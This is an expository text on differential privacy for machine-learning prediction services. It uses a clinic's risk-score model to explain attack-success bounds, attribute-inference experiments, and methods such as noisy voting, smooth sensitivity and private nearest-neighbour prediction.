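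Let $f(\alpha)$ be a miss rate that no test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ can beat, for any pair of neighbouring datasets. If the output carried no information, every test would amount to a biased coin, and $f(\alpha)$ would equal $1-\alpha$. If the output gave the answer away, $f$ would be zero everywhere. For pure epsilon, the definition applied to the events "declares yes" and "declares no" gives

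$$f(\alpha)=\max\{\,1-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\; e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha)\,\}.$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate must miss at least 86% of the true cases.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, turn this curve into a limit on attacks. Let $b$ be the baseline, the best success rate without the output. Then

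$$\text{success}\;\le\;1-f(b).$$

The proof compares the real output with one computed after replacing the target's record with a fixed stand-in. The stand-in output contains nothing about the target's own value, so an attack on it names the true value with probability at most $b$. If naming the true value counts as a positive result in a test for the real record, then the test's false-alarm rate is at most $b$. On the real data, the attack can therefore succeed with probability at most $1-f(b)$, because a higher success rate would put the test's miss rate below $f(b)$, the minimum the privacy guarantee allows. Averaging over the values the target might have preserves the inequality because $f$ is convex. The stand-in can also be no record at all, so the bound holds under an add-or-remove guarantee without doubling the privacy parameter.

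When the guarantee is a pure replacement epsilon, the odds bound is stricter than the curve bound. At $\varepsilon=1$ and a 50% baseline, the odds bound limits success to 73%, compared with 82% for the curve bound. The odds bound compares the "yes" data with the "no" data directly. The curve bound uses only the fact that each resembles the stand-in, and two datasets can each lie within $e^{\varepsilon}$ of a third while differing from each other by more than that.

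For Gaussian noise, the curve gives a tighter limit than epsilon alone. For the clinic's published diabetes average, a noise standard deviation of about 0.0007 gave $\varepsilon=0.5$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. If only epsilon were known about the noise, an outsider who starts at even odds on one patient could be right up to 62% of the time. The true curve for Gaussian noise is $f(\alpha)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-r)$, where $r$ is the sensitivity divided by the noise standard deviation, here about 0.14. This curve lowers the limit to 56%.

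### The 2020 Census

The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 results with differential privacy, and the state-level release has $\varepsilon=10.6$ at $\delta=10^{-10}$. Going by the table of odds, that is hardly a guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues calculated the worst-case advantage, the most by which an attacker's success could exceed the baseline, whatever the baseline. For the same noise, the standard conversion from epsilon and delta gives more than 99 percentage points, an earlier method that uses a finer summary of the noise gives 73, and their curve gives 52.

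An advantage of 52 points is still large. For an attacker trying to learn whether somebody has a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, however, Kulynych and colleagues put the advantage below 0.001 points. That figure is low partly because it measures the gain in overall accuracy. Always guessing "no" is already right 99.99% of the time, which leaves at most 0.01 points to gain. If the secret is instead one of 10,000 equally likely values, such as a four-digit code, an attacker's chance of naming it could rise from 0.01% to about 1% on a Gaussian curve with the same 52-point maximum.

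Better accounting also reduces the noise needed for the same level of privacy. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts, adding noise during training. They required that no attacker's chance of reconstructing a record rise by more than 15 percentage points. Using their curve, they met this limit with about 20% less noise than the earlier method needed, and accuracy rose from 52%, barely above chance, to 70%. In an image-recognition task with a 25-point limit, accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%. Both experiments added noise during training, but the bound covers any released output, so a service that adds noise to its scores could use the same calculation.

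### Is the assumed attacker too strong?

These bounds assume an attacker who knows how the noise works and has every record except the target's. Kulynych and colleagues also let the attacker plant records in the data. Standard analyses of DP-SGD, the usual method for training neural networks privately, assume the attacker also knows the combined contribution of everyone else in the batch at every training step. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes this extra knowledge as "not realistically available".

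Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*, considered a weaker attacker. The organisation trains on a random half of its records, and the attacker, who does not know which half, has to decide whether a given record was used. Izzo and colleagues show that the attacker's uncertainty about the other records sometimes reduces the amount of added noise needed.

Their paper also shows a weakness of this relaxation. A procedure that publishes each training record in full with some tiny probability satisfies their definition, because an attacker rarely gains anything. But the procedure has no finite epsilon, and it fully exposes the record of any patient it publishes. An average over outcomes can hide this harm, whereas a pure epsilon limits what the attacker learns from every possible output.

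The better argument for assuming a strong attacker is that nobody can list what real attackers know, or will know in ten years. Kifer and colleagues suggest that even experts would disagree about it. If the independence condition holds, a bound that holds against somebody with all the other records also holds against somebody with fewer, so the clinic does not have to guess what an attacker knows. The assumption is a sound basis for a promise to patients, though it is a poor forecast of what will happen to them. It also accounts for less of the apparent pessimism than critics suggest, since the fall from 99 to 52 points in the Census example came entirely from better arithmetic, against the same attacker.

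### Bounds fitted to the attacker's starting point

Swanberg and colleagues keep the strong attacker but let the organisation specify what the attacker wants to learn and how likely they are to guess it without the released score. For one target and a pure epsilon, their formula is the limit on the odds, and they extend it to attacks on many people at once and to approximate guesses. For Gaussian noise, they choose the pair that gives the lowest limit from all the epsilon and delta pairs the noise satisfies. They report substantially tighter limits than the general bound of Kulynych and colleagues at every privacy level they compared.

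Kulynych and colleagues also have a sharper formula for yes/no attributes, which finds the test with the fewest errors overall, given how common the attribute is. For the noisy diabetes average, the limits on an attacker's success are:

| Bound | Diabetes 50% likely beforehand | Diabetes 10% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| No output at all | 50% | 90% |
| Kulynych and colleagues, any attribute | 55.7% | 92.3% |
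| Swanberg and colleagues | 52.8% | 90.6% |
| Kulynych and colleagues, yes/no formula | 52.8% | 90.0% |

The yes/no formula gives the best possible attacker's exact performance against this noise. It is the formula to use for the clinic's hidden attribute.

The epsilon needed to protect a value depends heavily on how likely an attacker is to guess it beforehand. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the largest epsilon that stops an attacker from closing more than 5% of the gap between their initial probability and certainty. It is 17.8 for a random nine-digit number, 2.37 for names in a collection of company emails, and 0.25 for the most common nine-digit password. By the same formula, it is 0.42 for a yes/no attribute if the attacker starts at 10% and 0.10 if they start at 50%.

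This explains why attacks have failed in experiments at enormous epsilons. Swanberg and colleagues cite reconstruction attacks that failed at values from 100 to a billion, but those attackers were trying to recover whole training examples, which are very hard to guess. One yes/no fact about a patient is among the easiest secrets to guess, so those failures are weak evidence that the clinic's patients are safe. A better attack could also still succeed at the same epsilons.

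Bounds that depend on a baseline can also mislead. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation can make its risk look small by choosing an unrealistically low baseline, and Swanberg and colleagues worry that their results will tempt people to weaken protections. The clinic might use a baseline of 10%, the share of similar patients who have had the treatment. But an outsider who once saw the patient leave a treatment centre might start with a suspicion of 50%, which one score can raise to 73% at $\varepsilon=1$.

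## Inferences the guarantee does not cover

An outsider can learn something about a patient from a clinic's risk scores even if the clinic never trained its model on that patient's record. Differential privacy allows this because it limits only the effect of any one record. Much attribute inference relies on patterns that run through thousands of records and barely change when any one is removed, so noise that hides a single record leaves them nearly intact.

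In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) return to the smoker whose cancer risk is known from studies of other people. In their version, researchers had established the link between smoking and cancer before he was born, so withholding his data could not have protected him.

### Why the noise leaves patterns visible

The clinic's model gave a score of 0.30 with past treatment and 0.25 without it. Laplace noise of scale 0.005 makes each score differentially private at $\varepsilon=1$ and usually moves it by less than 0.015. The exact scores raised the outsider's estimate from 10% to 11.8%. The noisy scores will usually put it between 10.7% and 13%, whether or not the clinic used the patient's record.

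An inference of this kind can raise an outsider's odds by more than the guarantee seems to allow, because the limit applies to an attacker who already has everyone else's records. Suppose a hospital group fits the same model to a million patients. One patient can then move a score by at most 0.00005, so noise of scale 0.0005 is enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the two scores are 0.40 and 0.25, the noise barely affects them, and for a patient who returned to hospital the outsider's odds rise by a factor of 1.6, which takes the estimate from 10% to 15%. The limit for two answers at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is a factor of $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, which would take the estimate only to 12%. An attacker with everyone else's records would have found the link between treatment and relapse in them and started at 15%. The outsider, who did not know the link, started at 10% and learned it from the scores.

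Differential privacy extends to groups, but the protection weakens quickly as the group grows. If $k$ records change together, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) note in *Attribute Privacy* that this guarantee is meaningful only when $k$ is small relative to the dataset. The link between treatment and relapse might depend on the records of 1,000 treated patients, and $e^{1000\varepsilon}$ is too large to be a useful limit at any epsilon a service would use.

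Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, built an attack entirely from differentially private statistics. The attack uses a naive Bayes classifier, which predicts a sensitive value from how common that value is and how often each of the person's other attributes occurs alongside it. It needs only counts, such as the number of married people who work more than 60 hours a week. One person adds 1 to a single count per attribute, so with $m$ attributes the sensitivity is $m$. For epsilon between 0.1 and 1, the noise on each count has one or two digits, which is small compared with the many counts that run into the thousands in a table of 30,718 people.

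Cormode tried to predict people's occupation and marital status. Always guessing the most common answer is right 13% of the time for occupation, which has 14 categories, and 45% of the time for marital status. The attack's accuracy fell only gradually as the noise grew, and it still had some success at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The attack was about as accurate on people whose records had not contributed to the counts. For marital status, the classifier gave one answer a probability above 80% for more than 8,000 people, and in some tests predictions this confident were right 85% of the time.

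### What the model adds to a good guess

An attack that works equally well on people outside the training data may still need the model, because the attacker may have no other source for the pattern it relies on. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans measured how much the model adds. They gave an attacker some complete records from the same population as the training data and compared what the attacker could infer with and without the model.

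For each of two datasets, Jayaraman and Evans trained a small neural network on 50,000 records. Texas-100X holds 925,128 hospital stays from 441 Texas hospitals, and the model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient underwent. Census19 holds 1,676,013 records from the 2019 US census survey, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than \$90,000 a year. The hospital model overfitted, with 61% accuracy on its training data and 46% on new patients. The census model hardly overfitted, with 88% accuracy on its training data and 86% on new records.

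Average accuracy was a poor measure of the threat. When the hidden attribute was race in the census data, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, while choosing the race for which the model scored the true outcome highest was right 6% of the time. A real attacker may also care only about finding some people with a particular value. Jayaraman and Evans had the attacker rank 10,000 people from the training data and name the 100 most likely to be Hispanic in the hospital data or Asian in the census data. They measured precision, the share of those 100 who had the value. Picking hospital patients at random gives a precision of 0.28, because 28% of them were Hispanic.

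The attacker without access to the model used imputation, training a separate neural network on the known records to predict the hidden value from the other attributes. The black-box attacker also used the score the model gave to the true outcome when the record had "Hispanic" filled in. The white-box attacker, who could see inside the model, set ethnicity to "Hispanic" in all the known records and looked for the ten neurons whose activity best separated the people who really were Hispanic from the rest. Both attackers with access to the model used a decision tree to combine what they got from it with the imputation.

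| Precision on the top 100 hospital patients | 5,000 known records | 500 known records | 50 known records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

An attacker with 5,000 known records gained almost nothing from the model. With 50, imputation did worse than picking at random, while the white-box attack was right about half the time. The gap was larger on the census data, where an attacker with 500 known records got a precision of 0.25 from imputation and 0.82 from the white-box attack alone. The small-sample figures are rough, since imputation did better with 50 census records than with 500. An attacker's records can also come from the wrong population. When the attacker had 5,000 records from only the smallest Texas hospitals, which treat fewer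 Hispanic patients, the precision of imputation fell from 0.62 to 0.44.

The black-box attack performed much worse. Without imputation, its precision on the hospital data was 0.28, the same as random picking, and when it beat imputation, the margin was mostly within the variation between runs. An outsider who sees only the clinic's scores is limited to this kind of attack, so the white-box results overstate the threat to a service that keeps its model private. But ethnicity probably does little to predict which operation a patient had. Where the hidden attribute strongly affects the prediction, as the VKORC1 gene does for warfarin doses, an outsider can learn a good deal from the outputs alone.

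Jayaraman and Evans then tested two defences. The first was to remove the most exposed people from the training data. They deleted the records of about 39 Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack identified but imputation would have missed, then retrained the model. About 23 of these patients remained exposed, and about 11 others became exposed. Deletion could not help much if the attack relied on what the model had learned from other people's records.

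The second defence was private training at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. It reduced the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30% but did not stop the attacks. With 5,000 known records, the combined white-box attack went from 0.64 to 0.62, and with 50 it went from 0.50 to 0.52. On the census data, the white-box attack alone rose from 0.85 to 0.88. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the training noise may have strengthened the link between some neurons and race, even as it obscured individual records.

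Against the privately trained models, the white-box attack was about as precise on people outside the training data as on those inside it. Its precision was 0.48 outside and 0.49 inside for the hospital data, and 0.89 outside and 0.88 inside for the census data. Differential privacy bounds this difference, which was already tiny, but not the difference between having the model and not having it. With 50 known hospital records, precision was still 0.46 with the model and 0.24 without it. These experiments added the noise during training, but a guarantee for noisy scores also applies to one record at a time, so it doesn't bound the advantage of having the model either.

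### Whether a statistical inference is a privacy harm

Kenny and colleagues studied the US Census Bureau's new privacy system by predicting the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. They found that predictions built on the Bureau's differentially private trial data were as accurate as those built on the 2010 figures, and concluded that the new system might not protect privacy universally. Bun and colleagues replied that the result showed the system working as intended, and that to call the prediction a violation is "to define science to be a privacy attack". They argued that the prediction concerns a relationship between name, place and ethnicity, so it changes if a person moves across the country or takes another name.

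Kifer and colleagues also object to comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a release, since any useful finding would then count as a breach. Izzo and colleagues illustrate such a breach with a hypothetical model that predicts blood pressure from other measurements and was trained only on people with a certain chronic disease. If those measurements relate to blood pressure differently in healthy people, anyone who has a person's measurements and blood pressure can check whether they fit the model, and so get evidence about whether the person has the disease. Any version of the model accurate enough to be useful would allow this.

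Cormode disagrees, arguing that "an attack is in the eye of the beholder". An attacker who becomes confident of somebody's private information does not care whether that person contributed to the study behind the inference. Cormode gives the example of a genetic study that costs millions of dollars. No attacker would pay for it, but once the researchers publish the statistics, anybody can build a predictor from them for free. Wrong inferences also do harm, as when an insurer denies cover because of one. The certainty an attacker needs depends on the use. A blackmailer can tolerate a few false accusations, while the police may need much stronger grounds for a warrant.

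Jayaraman and Evans take a position between these. If the pattern is already public, an attacker can use imputation, and releasing the model adds no risk. If it is not, the model may be the attacker's only source, which they consider a legitimate cause for alarm. They also point out that a person cannot prevent such an inference by withholding data. *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (Ji, Lipton and Elkan, 2014) distinguishes population privacy from individual privacy. Disclosing that members of a family are prone to a genetic condition breaches the first, and disclosing that one patient has it breaches the second. The paper instead treats the fact that people canneasily protect themselves against disclosures about their group as a reason to leave population privacy out of its definition.

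Neither side disputes the measurements. Bun and colleagues ask whether contributing data made a person worse off, while Cormode asks whether the release did. The first question is the right one for a person deciding whether to join a study, and differential privacy answers it well. Cormode's question matters more for a clinic deciding whether to let outsiders query a model, because the clinic's decision can expose patients who have no way to opt out. The census case is a weak argument against Cormode, since the new data only let an attacker make predictions that the 2010 figures already supported. A clinic's model, by contrast, might contain a link that nobody outside the clinic knows.

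### Guarantees for one attribute or for a whole dataset

Ordinary differential privacy protects everything in a person's record, including details that are not secret. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes feature differential privacy, which protects only chosen entries. The inequality stays the same, but the neighbouring datasets may differ only in the protected entries of one record. At the clinic, the two datasets would differ only in one patient's past treatment.

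A guarantee that covers only the private entries of a record needs less noise. Mahloujifar and colleagues split the training error into a part they can compute from the public entries and a remainder, and add only enough noise to hide one person's effect on the remainder. For a logistic regression in which only the outcome is private, this lowers the largest possible effect of one record on a training step from $\sqrt2$ to 1, which cuts the noise by about 29%. On a set of shopping records with 600 inputs, treating 100 inputs and the label as public raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The gain was smaller on an advertising dataset, where the public inputs carried little information by themselves.

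They also prove that an attacker's success at guessing the protected entries is at most $1-f(b)$, the same form of limit that Kulynych and colleagues derived for ordinary differential privacy. The baseline $b$ is the success rate of a guesser who already knows the public entries and every general pattern, so the limit does not restrict what an outsider can infer from a pattern they learned from the model. Feature differential privacy also does not protect the public entries. A clinic could publish every patient's name and diagnosis and still satisfy the definition, as long as it never used the treatment column. The definition therefore gives no general protection against membership inference.

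Zhang and colleagues consider a different kind of secret, a property of the dataset as a whole. A hospital might want to hide what share of its patients have a disease, and an insurer's quotes might reveal how many of its customers are women. Their definition comes from a general framework called Pufferfish, in which the data owner lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and the probability distributions that might have produced the data. For every listed pair $s_i,s_j$ and every such distribution $\theta$, the procedure must satisfy

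$$\Pr[M(X)\in E\mid s_i,\theta]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X)\in E\mid s_j,\theta]+\delta .$$

The dataset $X$ is now random, so the probabilities reflect randomness in both the data and the noise. If $s_i$ stands for "more than a tenth of patients have had the treatment" and $s_j$ for "fewer than a tenth have", the published output must be about equally likely in either case.

Meeting the definition requires an assumption about the data that ordinary differential privacy does not need. The general method requires too much computation for most uses, and the efficient Gaussian version by Zhang and colleagues needs records that at least approximately follow a bell curve. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) relaxes these requirements, since the owner needs to know the relevant distributions only for the sensitive properties, not every attribute.

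Hiding the share of treated patients would not stop the outsider's inference, which depends on how treatment affects the risk of returning. If the clinic listed that effect as a secret, its scores would have to look much the same whether the effect was large or small, so the model could hardly use treatment in its predictions.

### The person whose details are sent in

Noise sized to protect the training data gives very little protection to a person whose record is queried. Suppose an outsider sees a new patient's risk score on a referral letter. The outsider knows everything about the patient except past treatment, and knows from earlier queries that a record like this one scores 0.30 with treatment and 0.25 without. An exact score would reveal whether the patient had the treatment. With Laplace noise of scale 0.005, a reported score of 0.30 is still $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely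 if the patient had it, which raises the outsider's estimate of the probability of treatment from 10% to 99.96%. Limiting the patient's exposure to $\varepsilon=1$ would take noise of scale 0.05, ten times as much, because the treatment changes the score by 0.05. A true score of 0.30 could then easily be reported as anything from 0.15 to 0.45.

Language models raise the same problem when their input contains private text. *DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hospital that lets patients match their symptoms against old doctors' notes, which contain names and other identifying details. Its method limits how far those details can influence the model's output. Software first tags the sensitive words. For each word of output, the method runs the model twice, once with the sensitive words blanked out and once with them present, to get two sets of probabilities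 for the next word. It then blends the two sets, giving the full text as much weight as it can while keeping the result within a set distance of the blanked version, and draws a word from the blend.

Thareja and colleagues tested this by having a model paraphrase European court cases. An attacker who knew the method, the model and the rest of the document had to pick the missing details from five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. With an ordinary paraphrase, the attacker was right up to 63% of the time. When the model paraphrased text with those details blanked out, the attacker was right up to 29% of the time, partly because the surrounding words still gave clues. With DP-Fusion, the attacker was right between 26% and 29% of the time. Earlier methods with formal guarantees either leaked far more or garbled the text.

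Most of the protection in this test came from the blanking. Blending recovered only a little quality. A second language model preferred DP-Fusion's paraphrases to those of the blanked text 56% of the time at the loosest setting and 45% at the strictest. The formal guarantee is also weak, because epsilon for a whole paraphrase ran from 16 to 66, and even at 16 an attacker's odds can grow almost nine-million-fold. So the evidence that the method protects people is that these particular attacks failed. The guarantee also covers only the words that the software tags, and an off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9% of the sensitive ones.

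## How much noise one confidence score needs

So far the clinic's noise has had a scale of 0.005, because no patient's record can change any of its risk scores by more than that. This limit holds because the clinic chose a small, regularised linear model. For a typical neural network, nobody can calculate a limit tight enough to be useful, so a service that runs one has to change how it produces its answers before a sensible amount of noise is enough.

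### Why the noise has to cover the worst case

Suppose the clinic measures a record's effect instead of proving a limit on it. It changes one patient's treatment entry, retrains the model, sees a score move from 0.2500 to 0.2507, and adds Laplace noise of scale 0.0007. For that patient and that query, the noise gives $\varepsilon=1$. But if another patient's record can move a score by 0.005, some outputs will be $e^{0.005/0.0007}$, or nearly 1,300, times as likely under one version of that record as under another. An outsider who thought the hidden attribute 10% likely could become 99% sure of it.

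Repeating the test for all 10,000 patients would not fix this. The guarantee has to hold for datasets that contain a patient the clinic has never met, whose odd record might move the score further. The amount of noise would also depend on the data, and an outsider who noticed unusually large noise could infer that the dataset included somebody with an unusual record.

### Regularised linear models

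Van der Maaten and Hannun prove a limit for linear models with a smooth convex loss, and the proof is short. Let $J$ be the training objective on one dataset, with its minimum at $\theta$, and let $J'$ be the objective on a neighbouring dataset, with its minimum at $\theta'$. Each objective has zero gradient at its own minimum. The regulariser makes the gradient of $J$ grow by at least $\lambda$ for every unit of distance from $\theta$, so

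$$\lambda\|\theta'-\theta\|\;\le\;\|\nabla J(\theta')\|\;=\;\|\nabla J(\theta')-\nabla J'(\theta')\|\;\le\;\frac{2K}{N}.$$

The equality holds because $\nabla J'(\theta')$ is zero, and the last step holds because the two objectives share every term except one. If inputs have length at most 1 and the loss has slope at most $K$, one record contributes at most $K/N$ to the gradient. Replacing a record removes one such contribution and adds another, which gives the factor of 2. Dividing by $\lambda$ shows that the parameters move by at most $2K/(N\lambda)$.

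For the clinic, $K=1$, which gives the familiar limit of 0.02 on the parameters and on the log-odds, or logit, $\theta^{\top}x$. The service computes the logit before converting it to a probability, and adding Laplace noise of scale $0.02/\varepsilon$ to the logit makes one answer private.

At $\varepsilon=1$ the noise scale is 0.02. A patient with a 73% risk has a logit of 1.0, and shifting the logit by 0.02 changes the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. The reported risk will usually lie between 71.9% and 74.3%, which is accurate enough for drawing up a list of patients to phone.

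The limit holds only if the clinic shortens over-long cases that outsiders send in, just as it shortened the training records, because a submitted case of length 10 would let one patient move the logit by 0.2. The proof also compares exact minima, so the training software has to run until its remaining error is much smaller than 0.02. If the clinic picks $\lambda$ by testing several values on its patients' records, that choice also depends on the data and can leak information. Van der Maaten and Hannun picked theirs that way and left the resulting leak out of their analysis for simplicity.

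Less data or weaker regularisation requires more noise. With 1,000 patients, or with $\lambda=0.001$, the noise scale rises to 0.2 and the 73% score typically moves by about 4 points. With both changes, the scale rises to 2, and the reported risk could easily be 27% or 95%. Stronger regularisation reduces the noise, but it also shrinks the parameters and pushes every score towards 50%.

For most patients the limit is very loose. A record's pull on the parameters is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so a patient whose true outcome the model thought 70% likely exerts 0.3 of the maximum pull. Replacing a record would move the parameters by as much as 0.02 only if the model was almost completely wrong about both the old record and its replacement, and the other 9,999 patients did nothing to hold the parameters in place. The clinic cannot simply lower the limit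 to remove this slack, because the amount of slack depends on the data.

The method extends to models with several possible outcomes. Van der Maaten and Hannun add a random vector to the logits, with $K=\sqrt2$ for the usual multi-class loss. If the clinic's model predicted one of ten outcomes, the noise on each logit would typically be about 0.09. Converting the noisy logits to probabilities is post-processing, so returning the full set of confidence scores counts as only one release. A service that answers many queries needs more noise on each, and the method performed poorly in van der Maaten and Hannun's experiments with 100 queries.

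### Why neural networks are harder

The proof needs a loss with a single minimum and a model that is linear in its inputs, and a deep network meets neither condition. Its training can end at many different sets of weights, and one changed record early on might lead it to a different set. Retraining a few times shows how much the output moved in those runs, but not the most it could move.

Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, consider exact calculation practically infeasible. It would require finding the worst case over every dataset near the real one, each of which trains a different network. Even the simpler problem of finding how far small changes to an input can change a fixed network's answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast way to solve it in general. Zhu and colleagues also consider the worst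 case intractable for such models, which is partly why they propose PAC privacy.

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so changing one training record can change it by at most 1. With this bound, $\varepsilon=1$ requires Laplace noise of scale 1, which changes the score by more than 0.5 about 61% of the time. That is too much for the score to be useful. Releasing only a hard label works slightly better. If the service codes the model's answer as 0 or 1, adds the same noise and reports whether the total exceeds 0.5, it returns a label different from the model's about 30% of the time.

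### Many models and a noisy vote

Subsample-and-aggregate avoids the problem without analysing the model. Suppose the clinic splits its 10,000 patients into 100 separate groups of 100 and trains one model on each group. Replacing one patient's record can change only one of the 100 models. Even if that model changes completely, the other 99 stay the same.

The service answers a query by counting how many models predict that the patient will return to hospital. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1 gives $\varepsilon=1$. The table shows one possible draw of noise for each of three patients.

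| Votes for "yes" out of 100 | Noise | Noisy count | Label returned | Chance that noise changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | +1.4 | 23.4 | no | below one in a trillion |
| 45 | −0.6 | 44.4 | no | 0.3% |
| 48 | +2.7 | 50.7 | yes | 7% |

Noise affects the result only when the vote is close. With more than two possible answers, changing one model's vote lowers one answer's count and raises another's, so the noise scale doubles to 2.

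Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which dates from 2016, uses this idea. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* that PATE calls the separate models teachers and uses their noisy votes to train another model, the student, which the owner can release. Dwork and Feldman instead use a soft majority vote. The service draws the label at random, with a probability that rises steeply with the label's votes, and adds no noise to the counts. In a two-way vote at $\varepsilon=1$, the draw can be set up so that each model that switches sides multiplies the odds of its new side by $e$. A 78–22 split then almost always gives the majority's answer, and a 52–48 split gives it 88% of the time.

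Voting works well when the models agree, and Dwork and Feldman show that accurate models must agree on most cases. If each model is wrong on 1% of cases, then more than a quarter of the models can be wrong at once on at most 4% of cases. On nearly all the others, the majority is large enough that the noise doesn't change the result. But this requires a question whose right answer can be learned. Nobody can predict with 99% accuracy who will return to hospital, and Dwork and Feldman warn that where models disagree, a majority vote may even reduce accuracy.

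For such cases they average the models' predictions and add Laplace noise to the average. If each of the clinic's 100 models returns a probability, one patient can change the average by at most $1/100$, so noise of scale 0.01 is enough at $\varepsilon=1$. An average of 0.73 would usually become a score between 0.70 and 0.76.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only 100 patients. If a tenth of patients have had the treatment, each model's training data includes about ten of them, too few to show much about what the treatment does. Fewer, larger groups would give better models but noisier averages. Van der Maaten and Hannun found that accuracy on handwritten digits rose with the number of models up to a point and then fell.

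Splitting the data doesn't help with the clinic's own logistic regression. If a model is trained on 100 patients with the same $\lambda$, one patient can move its logit by 2 instead of 0.02, and averaging 100 such models brings this back to 0.02. The method is useful for models that have no other limit on one patient's influence, such as neural networks or decision trees.

### Limits that depend on the data

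When a patient gets 22 votes out of 100, replacing any one of the clinic's records is unlikely to change the label. Ordinary noise is scaled as if every vote were tied. In 2007 Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith devised smooth sensitivity, which adds less noise to queries like this patient's without leaking anything through the amount of noise.

The starting point is the local sensitivity, the most that one changed record could move the output starting from the actual dataset. It cannot set the noise directly, because it might be zero for one dataset and large for its neighbour. Smooth sensitivity also considers datasets further away and discounts them by distance:

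$$S(D)=\max_{k\ge 0}\; e^{-\beta k}A_k(D),$$

where $A_k(D)$ is the largest local sensitivity of any dataset that differs from $D$ in at most $k$ records. Between neighbouring datasets, $S$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ keeps the amount of noise from giving much away. Laplace noise of scale $2S/\varepsilon$ then gives an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee if $\beta$ is at most $\varepsilon/(2\ln(2/\delta))$, which is about 0.041 at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$.

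Suppose a network labels a patient "will not return", and would still do so if any 50 training records were different. Then $S$ is at most $e^{-50\times0.041}\approx0.13$, so the noise scale is 0.26 instead of 1 with ordinary noise, and the chance of returning the wrong label falls from 30% to 7%. For a patient right at the cut-off, $S$ is 1 and the scale is 2, so the chance rises to 39%. The clinic cannot switch to ordinary noise just for patients at the cut-off, because the training data determines which patients those are.

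The difficult part is proving that a label would stay the same if 50 training records changed. Wicker and colleagues do it by tracking, throughout training, a range for each parameter that must contain its true value whichever $k$ records changed. At each step they cap every entry of each record's gradient and widen the ranges by assuming that the $k$ unknown records shift the parameters as far as the cap allows in the worst direction. After training, they run the query through the network with every parameter allowed to take any value in its range. If the label never changes, it is safe for that $k$. A run for one $k$ takes two to four times as long as ordinary training, and fewer than ten values of $k$ usually give most of the benefit.

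They tried this on retinal scans by fine-tuning the last layers of a model that had already learned from public images. The fine-tuning used 7,754 scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina. For small values of $k$, the labels of well over 90% of test scans were provably safe. With noise set by smooth sensitivity, the model stayed accurate at values of $\varepsilon$ up to ten times smaller than ordinary noise allowed. A tighter cap on the gradients made more labels safe but lowered the model's accuracy on the new scans. That accuracy ranged from about 60% to 86%.

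A second test used a small network trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The language model GPT-2 first turned each review into 768 numbers. The network was right about 80% of the time, and some of its labels were guaranteed to stay the same even if 50 records changed. These guarantees weakened the longer the network trained.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a favourable setting, since both experiments relied mostly on a public model and only a small part learned from private data. The ranges can also be far too wide, because the method assumes that all parameters reach their individual worst cases at once. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which develops the same technique, reports that this approach often needs large batches or few passes through the data to give useful guarantees, and that the guarantees are weaker for models with many possible answers.

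The 2024 method protects only a label. Ghitu and Wicker extend it to outputs that can be any number, by measuring how far apart the outputs at neighbouring distances could be. They tested it on a network that predicts house prices in California. Ordinary noise had to cover a range of ten standard deviations, and at $\varepsilon=1$ its errors were 4.5 times as large as those of their method. A logit can also be any number, so their method could in principle protect a network's confidence score, but they did not test this.

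Their most accurate method with $\delta=0$ was still the older one, which averages separate models and adds Laplace noise. Smooth sensitivity with $\delta=0$ needs Cauchy noise, whose very heavy tails put about 6% of draws more than ten times the noise's scale from zero, compared with about one in 22,000 for Laplace noise. With $\delta=10^{-5}$ they could use Laplace noise throughout, and they got the best results by combining the two approaches, applying smooth sensitivity to each separate model.

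### Asking similar patients

A service can also answer queries without training a model on the private data. In nearest-neighbour prediction, it finds the people in that data who most resemble the queried person and predicts by a vote among their outcomes. Only those neighbours affect the answer, so Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Private Prediction Strikes Back!*, count the privacy loss only for them.

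Each person in the training data starts with the same privacy allowance. For each query, the service selects as neighbours everyone whose similarity to the queried person exceeds a fixed threshold, and adds Gaussian noise to the number selected. It then totals the neighbours' votes for each outcome, weighted by similarity, adds noise that increases with the number of neighbours, and returns the outcome with the highest noisy total. Each query uses a small fixed amount of each neighbour's allowance for the count, plus an amount for the vote that shrinks as the group grows. A vote in a group of 1,000 uses about a hundredth of what it uses in a group of 10. Once a person's allowance runs out, the service stops using their record.

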